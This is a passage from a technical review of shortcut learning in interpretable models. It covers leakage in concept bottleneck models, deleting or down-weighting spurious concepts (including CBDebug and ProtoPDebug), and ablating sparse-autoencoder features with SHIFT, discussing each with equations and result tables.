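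For bottlenecks on a fixed backbone, linear algebra explains the effect. Each score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features $h$, so the scores together are $\hat c = Vh$, where row $j$ of the matrix $V$ is the direction for concept $j$. Suppose some direction $w$ detects water, so that $w^\top h$ is high for images with water. If weights $a$ exist with $w = V^\top a$, then

$$a^\top \hat c = a^\top V h = w^\top h$$

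and the label predictor can rebuild the water detector from the concept scores, whatever their names are. With as many independent concept directions as features, such weights exist for every $w$. Earlier studies that De Santis and colleagues cite confirm this: a bottleneck with an untrained concept layer can match the original network once the number of concepts approaches the number of features, and random words can do as well as sensible ones with about half that number. In De Santis and colleagues' own bird experiments, the backbone had 512 features and the bottlenecks on it had 208, 278 and 535 concepts, so this is a realistic danger unless most of the final weights are zero.

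Leakage can also come from how concepts are labeled. VLG-CBM, one of the methods De Santis and colleagues tested, assigns each concept to certain species and runs an object detector for it only on photographs of those species. When they replaced its concepts with nonsense such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. A concept that can be marked present only in photographs of one species is almost a label for that species. When they ran the detector for every concept on every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words if few concepts could contribute to a prediction.

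High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck uses its concepts as their names suggest. None of these tests used a known shortcut, but if scores for "bird pizza" can identify a species, scores for beaks can also identify a background.

### Scores that do not depend on their concept

A concept predictor can also be highly accurate without relying only on features of the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that Margeloiu and colleagues gave early evidence of this in 2021 using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a score.

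*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) measured the problem by blacking out parts of images. Hiding a bird's tail should change the "tail colour" score, but hiding its beak should not. In a standard bottleneck, covering the relevant body part changed the concept scores by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. For the label-free model, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052. In one example, the tail-colour prediction stayed the same when the tail was completely hidden, and Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the colour from the body or head. The masks covered parts of the bird, so these figures do not measure reliance on the background. More direct evidence of that reliance comes from TravelingBirds, where concept errors roughly doubled.

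The gap was wider on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The figures were 0.144 for the relevant object and 0.095 for an unrelated one. This may be because objects in a scene vary more freely than the body parts of one species. Raman and colleagues proved that if a concept correlates strongly enough with others, a predictor can predict it with low error from the others alone. They also found that scores depended less on irrelevant features when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

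A concept predictor can depend on irrelevant parts of an image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues drew artificial images in which each position independently holds a triangle or a square, and a seven-layer concept predictor was 100% accurate on them. Yet by searching for the most damaging change outside the relevant shape, they could move a concept's score from one extreme to the other. This was a worst case, and covering an unrelated shape moved the score by only 0.052, compared with 0.500 for the relevant one.

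Measures of leakage can miss this failure. A network could predict every concept in the TravelingBirds training set from the background, because the background there determines the species, and the species determines the concept labels. Its concept scores would then match the true concepts exactly, so $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$ would be zero on the training data even though every prediction relied on the shortcut. Low leakage shows that the concept scores carry no information about the label beyond the true concepts in that dataset, but it doesn't show that the model uses the bird to predict them. Testing that requires changing the background and checking whether the concept scores change.

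### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before it reaches the label predictor. In Lockhart and colleagues' version of the odd/even task, this cut accuracy from 67.3% to 50.5%, the level expected from two uninformative concepts. With a rich set of concepts, rounding may lower accuracy only slightly. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a standard bottleneck with 112 bird concepts scored 67.5% with real-valued scores and 67.3% with binary ones. On CIFAR-100, with 892 concepts, accuracy fell from 39.3% to 38.0%. The paper's own model, which also uses binary concepts but accounts for how they occur together, reached 72.4% on the birds.

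Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a concept. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists of points whose concept is impossible to determine, so the concept predictor's uncertainty helps identify the label. Accuracy was 99.7% with real-valued scores and 51.9% with binary ones. To preserve this uncertainty, they run the concept predictor many times with random parts switched off, round each output, and average the results. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on that dataset and left the odd/even task at 50.2%. Averaging the unrounded outputs let information leak again, with accuracy of 64.9% on the odd/even task.

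Binary concept scores can still leak a simple shortcut. If a bird's background is either water or land, a single binary concept that the network predicts from the background is enough to convey which one it is.

A second approach leaves the scores alone but limits how many of them can matter, as De Santis and colleagues do to keep explanations short. If $u_{k,r}^{(i)}$ is the size of concept $k$'s score times its weight for class $r$ on image $i$, the number they limit, averaged over $N$ images and $R$ classes, is

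$$\text{NCC} = \frac{1}{N R} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s),r}^{(i)} \ge 0.95 \sum_{k} u_{k,r}^{(i)}\Big\}$$

where $u_{(s),r}^{(i)}$ is the $s$-th largest contribution. A low limit makes it harder to rebuild a hidden feature from many scores. On the bird photographs, the label-free model's accuracy at a limit of five was 13 percentage points below its average over limits from 5 to 30. On skin lesions, where the original network was 79.4% accurate, De Santis and colleagues' own model reached 72.8% at a limit of five. They acknowledge that the limit does not eliminate leakage, since models trained on random words still did much better than chance. For shortcuts the protection is weaker still. The two beak concepts in the earlier example carry the whole background and would pass a limit of two.

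Almudévar and colleagues change the loss itself, so that each score has to be predictable from its concept. For yes-or-no concepts the extra term is, up to a constant factor,

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(\hat c_j(x) - 3\,t_j\big)^2$$

with $t_j = 1$ if concept $j$ is present and $-1$ if it is absent. The term pulls the score of every image with a hooked beak towards the same value, 3, so less variation remains that could reveal the background. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strict this is. To measure leakage, they withheld some attributes from the concept list and computed how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts already explain. The table compares a standard bottleneck with the strictest version of theirs.

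| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strictest | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the method removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy fell sharply because the listed concepts contain little information about the label. It removed less on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 nearly all the leakage remained even at the strictest setting. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lost accuracy as a defect, because that accuracy came from information the concepts were never supposed to contain.

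The Shapes3D results also show that a leakage measure can mislead, because checking a bottleneck for one suspected shortcut reveals little about others. The withheld attributes were the floor and wall colours, which makes this the closest of the five tests to a background shortcut. At the mildest setting, the scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about those colours, but the model still named the shape correctly in every image. The concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, so the scores must still have carried a great deal of information about the shape.

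### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost never complete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can name every useful property in advance. A model without leakage can then be no more accurate than its list allows. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Write the extra, unnamed part of the scores as $R$. Sufficiency requires that $R$ contains whatever the image says about the label beyond the concepts:

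$$I(y; R \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

Localization requires information about each concept to stay in the part of the score that a person overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalizes the model for predicting the wrong label after someone has set every concept to its true value.

The main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck designed not to leak was 47.6% accurate, while a hybrid model with the same concepts, 500 unnamed units and the new loss term reached 73.3%. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well (an AUROC of 93.7%, compared with 93.9%), and its accuracy improved more than the non-leaking model's when a simulated expert corrected them. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the non-leaking model, compared with 4.5 between two non-leaking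 models trained from different random starts and 2.0 for the hybrid without the extra loss term. These results show that leakage does not always make corrections ineffective.

The argument does not apply to shortcuts, and Espinosa Zarlenga does not claim that it does, calling concerns about shortcuts legitimate but setting them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. The sufficiency condition does not distinguish useful cues from spurious ones. The group sizes in the Waterbirds training set imply that the background alone removes 0.54 of the 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the label. If the listed bird concepts do not fully determine the label and the background supplies some of the missing information, the model must keep the background information to satisfy the condition.

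The evidence that this leakage is harmless would look much the same if the leaked information were a shortcut. On test photographs with the same skew as the training set, a leaked background raises accuracy. Correcting concepts would still help on average, but for a waterbird on land, the background signal would remain in the unnamed units. Comparing the five largest weights reveals little about the hundreds of smaller ones. The unnamed units matter, since the hybrid model was 26 percentage points more accurate than the bottleneck without them.

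Part of the defence still holds when the goal is to remove shortcuts. Forbidding leakage lowers accuracy and does not stop a network from predicting "webbed feet" from water in the background. If some information has to bypass the concepts, it is better kept in separate units than mixed into the score for a concept such as the beak, because a developer can then compare accuracy on mismatched backgrounds with those units on and off. If the model classifies waterbirds on land more accurately with the units off, they were probably carrying the shortcut.

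## Deleting spurious concepts from a bottleneck and retraining

A developer who finds "beach" among a model's concepts for waterbirds can simply delete it. With a linear label predictor, class $r$ gets the score

$$z_r = b_r + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{rj}\,\hat c_j$$

Setting $w_{rj}$ to zero stops concept $j$ from affecting that class on any image. The edit takes seconds and needs no data, but its effect depends on whether the remaining concepts can replace the deleted one without reintroducing the shortcut.

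### Setting weights to zero

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested deletion in ten MetaShift scenarios, each with five object classes. In each scenario, one class always appeared with the same second object in training but not at test time. For example, every training image of a table also showed a dog, while the test images showed tables with cats. To delete the "dog" concept, they set its weight for the class "table" to zero.

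Deleting a large weight lowers the score of "table" on every image, so the model may stop predicting tables at all. A second version of the edit compensates by scaling up the positive weights that remain:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P \rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\tilde P} \rVert_1}\right)$$

Here $\lVert w_P \rVert_1$ is the sum of the deleted positive weights and $\lVert w_{\tilde P} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the remaining ones. If "dog" had a weight of 3 and two other concepts had weights of 1 each, deleting "dog" would raise the other two to 2.5 each and keep the total at 5. The table gives average accuracy over the ten scenarios for the plain bottleneck and the hybrid, which has a second path around the concepts.

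| Model | Unedited | Deletion | Deletion and rescaling | Fine-tuning on images like the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Most of the gain came from rescaling. In one scenario, tables appeared with books in training and with dogs in testing. Deleting "books" lowered accuracy from 60% to 58%, and rescaling then raised it to 78%, above the 72% from fine-tuning. The scores appear to cover only the class whose usual companion is missing at test time, so a model could improve them just by predicting that class more often. The gain therefore looks more like a result of predicting "table" more often than of ignoring books.

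A study with 30 volunteers, all machine-learning researchers or practitioners, gives better evidence. In each of nine scenarios, they saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for one class and chose which to delete, without seeing the effect on accuracy. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

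Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report accuracy over all five classes in this study. When the training cars all stood in snow, the volunteers' edits to the hybrid raised accuracy on cars from 64.0% to 80.7% and overall accuracy from 78.4% to 81.6%. Cars are one class in five, so the other four lost almost nothing. When the training forks all appeared with tomatoes, the edits raised accuracy on forks by 7.5 points but overall accuracy by only 0.6, so the other classes lost about a point each on average.

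In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the claim about editing. They generally did reproduce the claims that post-hoc bottlenecks preserve accuracy and need no labeled concept dataset.

### Pruning a non-linear bottleneck

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) ran a similar deletion test in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*. Their model replaces the weighted sum with a sum of curves, one per concept:

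$$z_r = b_r + \sum_{j} f_r^{(j)}(\hat c_j)$$

To find the curves, they fit an ensemble of decision trees to the concept scores and split its output into a separate contribution from each concept. This is a Hoeffding decomposition, which in general also allows joint terms for several concepts. Bénard and colleagues prove that the exact decomposition gives a zero curve to any concept that adds no information about the label once the others are known.

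The theorem is about redundant concepts, not spurious ones. In a biased training set, the background adds information about the label, so a background concept can count as relevant. On Waterbirds, for example, the model kept "harbor", "lake", "sea" and "tree".

On six MetaShift shifts, Bénard and colleagues deleted the spurious concepts without rescaling. Average accuracy over all five classes fell from 85.0% to 78.1% for a linear bottleneck and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the non-linear Hoeffding model.

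The worst case was a linear model trained on beds with cats and tested on beds with dogs. Deleting "cat" cut its accuracy on beds from 78% to zero. Before the edit, the model had recognised most of the beds even though the test images showed dogs, which counts against Bénard and colleagues' conclusion that it had relied entirely on the shortcut. The weight on "cat" may instead have been raising the bed score on every image, as a constant would. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 92% to 98% after the edit, which is consistent with a lower bed score. Rescaling is meant to prevent this kind of collapse.

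The Waterbirds results show what happened in each group when Bénard and colleagues deleted the background concepts and kept those that describe birds.

| Model | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unedited | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% |
| Linear, after deletion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Linear, deleted and retrained | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% |
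| Hoeffding, unedited | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Hoeffding, after deletion | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 36.1% |
| Hoeffding, deleted and retrained | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |

The figures in the table match those of a classifier that uses only the background. If they are correct, the linear model still sorted images perfectly by background after the background concepts were deleted, using concepts named after parts of birds. Bénard and colleagues describe it as a trivial predictor with no useful information left, but a model that always answered "landbird" would, unlike the model in the table, get every landbird right on both backgrounds.

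The Hoeffding model failed differently. Without its background concepts it called most birds landbirds, including nearly two thirds of the waterbirds on water.

Scores for background concepts such as "sea" probably also carry information about the bird, so these names are unreliable too. When Bénard and colleagues kept only the background concepts and retrained the linear model, it still classified 50.1% of landbirds on water correctly. A model that used only the background would get almost none of them right.

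### Why deletion alone falls short

Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deletion can fail. The remaining concepts may carry part of the deleted one through leakage, or the model may have relied so heavily on the shortcut that it never learned to use the core features. In a sparse bottleneck, "lake" and "forest" already classify most of the training images, so adding "duck-like body" barely reduces the loss and its weight stays near zero. Deleting "lake" then removes information that no other concept replaces.

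Their own results fit the second explanation. The post-hoc bottlenecks trained on Waterbirds used few concepts, and their average worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.9% when users deleted some. The prototype model PIP-Net had far more concepts left to use after deletions, and its average worst-group accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4%.

Retraining lets the model put more weight on core features it had underused. But the training set still pairs 95% of the birds with the matching background, so using the background still lowers the loss. The users had also judged only the concepts the model gave weight to. The post-hoc model's full concept list also contained "water", "river", "sand", "palm", "bush" and "bamboo", any of which could replace the deleted concepts. After ordinary retraining, PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy was 72.5%, lower than after deletion alone.

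### Forbidding a prototype

One way to stop a deleted concept from returning is to penalize the model for learning it again, as Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) propose for prototype models in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows a user each prototype on the training images that activate it most. If a prototype responds to something irrelevant, the program cuts out the region that contains 95% of the activation and adds it to a set of forbidden patches. The user can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them, and can also mark good prototypes to keep.

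Fine-tuning then adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}^y,\, q \in \mathcal{F}_y} \text{act}(p, q), \qquad \ell_{\text{remember}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}^y,\, q \in \mathcal{V}_y} \text{act}(p, q)$$

There are $v$ classes. For each class $y$, $\mathcal{P}^y$ is the set of prototypes, $\mathcal{F}_y$ the set of forbidden patches, and $\mathcal{V}_y$ the set of approved patches. The activation $\text{act}(p,q)$ is high when prototype $p$ and patch $q$ are similar. The forgetting term lowers the highest activation between a prototype and a forbidden patch, and the remembering term raises the lowest activation between a prototype and an approved patch. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle repeats until no bad ones remain.

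Bontempelli and colleagues argue that clicking on a prototype takes less effort than outlining the irrelevant pixels in many images, and that a click applies to every image at once. They report that ProtoPDebug outperformed earlier debugging methods with much less annotation. But when Enouen and Galhotra applied ProtoPDebug to PIP-Net, it did not improve worst-group accuracy, which went from 71.9% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and stayed at 52.4% on MetaShift. A likely reason is that the penalty covers only the patches a user has seen. The background still predicts the label as well as before, and a forest contains many patches that look different from the forbidden ones.

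### How CBDebug changes the training data

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to weaken the correlation in the training data. The model already has a score for each deleted concept, so nobody needs to label the background of each image. CBDebug collects these scores into a vector $v_i$ for every training image $x_i$. If a user deletes "lake" and "forest", $v_i$ contains the lake and forest scores of image $i$, which together roughly describe its background.

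The next step, called permutation weighting, gives each image a weight that makes these scores as independent of the label as possible. It starts with the real pairs $(v_i, y_i)$ and makes a second set by shuffling the labels at random, so that in this set the background no longer predicts the label. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. If $\eta(y_i, v_i)$ is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the shuffled set, the weight of image $i$ is

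$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}$$

For a perfect classifier and two sets of equal size, this works out to

$$u = \frac{p(v)\,p(y)}{p(v, y)} = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid v)}$$

An image therefore gets a large weight if its label is rare among images with similar backgrounds. The table compares the average weights that CBDebug assigned from one user's feedback with the weights that exact background labels would produce. The latter are calculated from the group sizes in the Waterbirds training set.

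| Group | Training images | Weight from exact labels | Average weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

The weights are in the right order, but the rare groups get only about half the weight they should. With exact labels, the correlation between background and label in the weighted data would be zero. With CBDebug's average weights, it falls from 0.87 to about 0.47, so the background is still a useful cue, though a much weaker one.

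Large weights on a few dozen images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images that fit the bias. The probability of altering an image is high when its weight is low:

$$p_{\text{aug}}(x_i) = \left(\frac{u_{\max} - u_i}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Raising $\gamma$ confines the changes to the images with the lowest weights. For PIP-Net, CBDebug pastes in patches that strongly activate a deleted concept, such as a piece of bamboo over a photograph of a duck on a lake. For the post-hoc model, it blends the photograph (75%) with a generated picture of the concept (25%). The label stays the same because the user has said the concept should not matter.

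Finally, the model trains again on the weighted and altered images. This updates the whole network in PIP-Net but only the last linear layer in the post-hoc bottleneck, whose concept scores therefore stay the same.

### Results with six users

Enouen and Galhotra told six computer science graduate students what a spurious correlation is and asked them to mark concepts that were irrelevant to the class. Each student then debugged both kinds of model on Waterbirds and MetaShift. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation across the six sessions, or across three training runs for the original models.

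| Method | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Deletion | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| Reweighting only | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
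| Augmentation only | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

CBDebug beat both deletion and ordinary retraining in all four columns. Its largest gain, on Waterbirds with the post-hoc model, is also the least certain, because a standard deviation of 16.2 over six sessions gives a standard error of about seven points. CBDebug can still be distinguished from ordinary retraining there, but not from reweighting alone, which did slightly better and also had higher average accuracy (80.0% compared with 73.6%).

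Augmentation alone did not help the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, perhaps because its image features are frozen and only the last layer can adapt to the altered images. In PIP-Net, where the whole network can adapt, the combination did better than either part alone. It also outperformed two methods that use no feedback on concepts, Just Train Twice (71.7% on Waterbirds) and Learning from Failure (75.4%).

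Some of the spread may come from disagreement between users. Two users judged each trained model, and their agreement on PIP-Net averaged 97.9% for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, compared with only 51.4% and 44.8% on the post-hoc models. This may be because a word such as "lacelike" is harder to judge than an image patch that plainly shows bamboo rather than a bird.

Even after CBDebug, the post-hoc model still scored below Sagawa and colleagues' standard network (60.0%). The gain partly repairs a weakness of this kind of bottleneck. PIP-Net's 79.4% is a more useful result, but it is well short of the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues' network reached when trained on balanced backgrounds.

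### Results with a language model as judge

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the users with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They gave it each concept's name and a description of the task, and it labeled the concept "spurious" or "not spurious". This let them add CelebA and the ISIC skin-lesion images. All results are for the post-hoc bottleneck over three runs. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last shows AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100.

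| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Deletion | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Ordinary retraining | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting only | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Augmentation only | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
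| CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

The language model marked more concepts as spurious than the users did, and plain deletion then reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to almost zero. CBDebug's worst-group accuracy was higher with the language model's feedback than with human feedback on Waterbirds (58.3% compared with 51.9%) but slightly lower on MetaShift (87.5% compared with 89.3%). Reweighting alone again did slightly better than CBDebug on Waterbirds, and also on CelebA. On Waterbirds, increasing $\gamma$ to 10, which reduces augmentation, raised CBDebug's worst-group accuracy to 62.5%, about the same as reweighting alone.

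On CelebA, the worst group improved by 42.6 points, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Ordinary retraining had raised the average to 79.9%.

The ISIC result is weak. The test splits are designed to test reliance on artefacts. The original model scored 39.3, where chance is 50, so it tended to rank benign lesions above malignant ones. CBDebug raised the score to 58.0, only 8 points above chance, and the standard deviation was larger than that margin. Augmentation alone made the ranking much worse. Enouen and Galhotra had already reduced the amount of augmentation in CBDebug for this dataset because they were concerned that blending generated pictures into medical images would distort them.

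### What replaced the deleted concepts

The five concepts with the largest weights for each class in a post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds show where the weight went after each kind of retraining.

| Class | Original | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | hooked seabird beak, beach, harbor, lake, gull-like body | sea, water, hooked seabird beak, gull-like body, duck-like body | duck-like body, hooked seabird beak, orange wings, orange eyes, orange nape |
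| Landbird | olive crown, tree-clinging-like body, forest, olive upper tail, tree | olive upper tail, bamboo, green primary color, tree-clinging-like body, olive breast | olive upper tail, iridescent bill, blue upper tail, olive crown, hawk-like body |

Ordinary retraining replaced the deleted scenery concepts with "sea", "water" and "bamboo". The new landbird list also includes "green primary color", which could describe either the forest or the bird. After CBDebug, all top five concept names refer to a bird.

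The concept names alone do not show whether CBDebug's model uses the bird. Few gulls or ducks have orange wings, so the three orange concepts may respond to something other than what their names describe. The group accuracies are stronger evidence that it does, because accuracy in the worst group would not have doubled if the model were still using background concepts under new names.

The same exchange occurred on MetaShift for the class "cat", where ordinary retraining replaced "bookcase" with "bedroom". The outcome on CelebA is more doubtful. Both kinds of retraining removed "male face" from the top concepts for dark hair and "female face" from those for blond hair. But the top five concepts for dark hair after CBDebug were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". Three of these are unrelated to hair or faces, and the language model could not have rejected them if they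 had little weight in the original model.

### A game agent that watched its opponent

Deletion worked much better when the concepts were exact. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots), which learn to play Atari games by trial and error. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas then compute relations such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values and is then converted into a decision tree that a person can read.

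In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A trained SCoBot's decision tree selected moves using the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then noticed that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more dependable signal.

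To check this, they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of the SCoBot and of ordinary deep networks that learned from the screen image all dropped to about the level of random moves. Maps of which pixels mattered to the deep networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so they had not revealed the problem.

Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. This agent could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent. In the normal game it won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could use the opponent's position.

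Neither of Enouen and Galhotra's reasons for failure applied here. The object positions came directly from the game's memory, so no trace of the opponent's paddle could remain in another object's coordinates. The list already included the ball's position, and the agent trained from scratch and had a reason to use it. Both problems are harder to avoid in an image classifier, which has to infer its concepts from pixels. A later version, in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), comes closer to that situation because it uses components that learn without labeled examples.

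## Ablating sparse-autoencoder features inside a network

A developer can delete a concept from a concept bottleneck because each score in that layer has a name. An ordinary network's activations are long lists of unnamed numbers, so a developer who wants to remove a shortcut first has to break them into parts that a person can judge. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for this in language models, and researchers have begun to use them on image classifiers too.

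### From neurons to features

A neuron is one number in the list. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less useful to inspect than they might seem. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to represent several.

Suppose a text classifier has only two neurons and represents three concepts as directions: female pronouns as (1, 0), nursing as (0.6, 0.8) and universities as (−0.6, 0.8). All three concepts affect the first neuron, so setting it to zero removes the pronoun signal but also turns both nursing and universities into (0, 0.8). The classifier can then no longer tell nurses from professors.

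A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions instead. It splits an activation vector $x$ into

$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $v_i$ of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active the feature is on this input. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A single layer computes the activities $f_i(x)$ from $x$ and sets negative values to zero. Training then minimises

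$$\lVert \epsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero on any given input. In the example, an autoencoder that found the three directions would let someone set the pronoun feature to zero and leave the other two untouched.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as there were numbers in each activation vector. Crowdworkers rated the features significantly more interpretable than neurons. There were also fewer features to check, since on a grammar task fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison somewhat favors the features, because each error term is a whole vector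 rather than a single number. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a shortcut could remain in them even if someone removed every related feature.

### The steps of SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). It starts from a classifier built on a language model and trained on biased data. The first step is to rank features by how much the classifier depends on them. If $m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's loss on a training example with label $y$, the effect of feature $i$ is the change in loss when the feature is set to zero:

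$$\text{effect}_i(x) = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

A large positive effect means the classifier was using the feature to predict the training label correctly. Computing the exact effect takes a separate run of the model for each feature, whereas one backward pass gives the approximation for all features. The approximation assumes the loss changes linearly with the feature's value, and it underestimates effects in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore used a slower version that computes gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They summed each feature's effects over the words of each text, averaged the sums over texts, and kept the features whose average was above a threshold.

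Next, a person judges whether each remaining feature is relevant to the task. To decide, they look at the passages from a large text collection that activate the feature most strongly and the words whose predicted probability changes most when the feature is off. The third step sets every feature judged irrelevant to zero. An optional fourth step trains the classifier again on the same biased data with those features still off, in case the ablation has disturbed the relevant features.

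### The Bias in Bios test

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. This training set is harder to learn from than that of Waterbirds, where 5% of the images go against the shortcut.

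The ranking step left 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The table compares SHIFT with several alternatives, two of which had an unfair advantage because Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons or features that mattered most for predicting gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
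|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck on the same model | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

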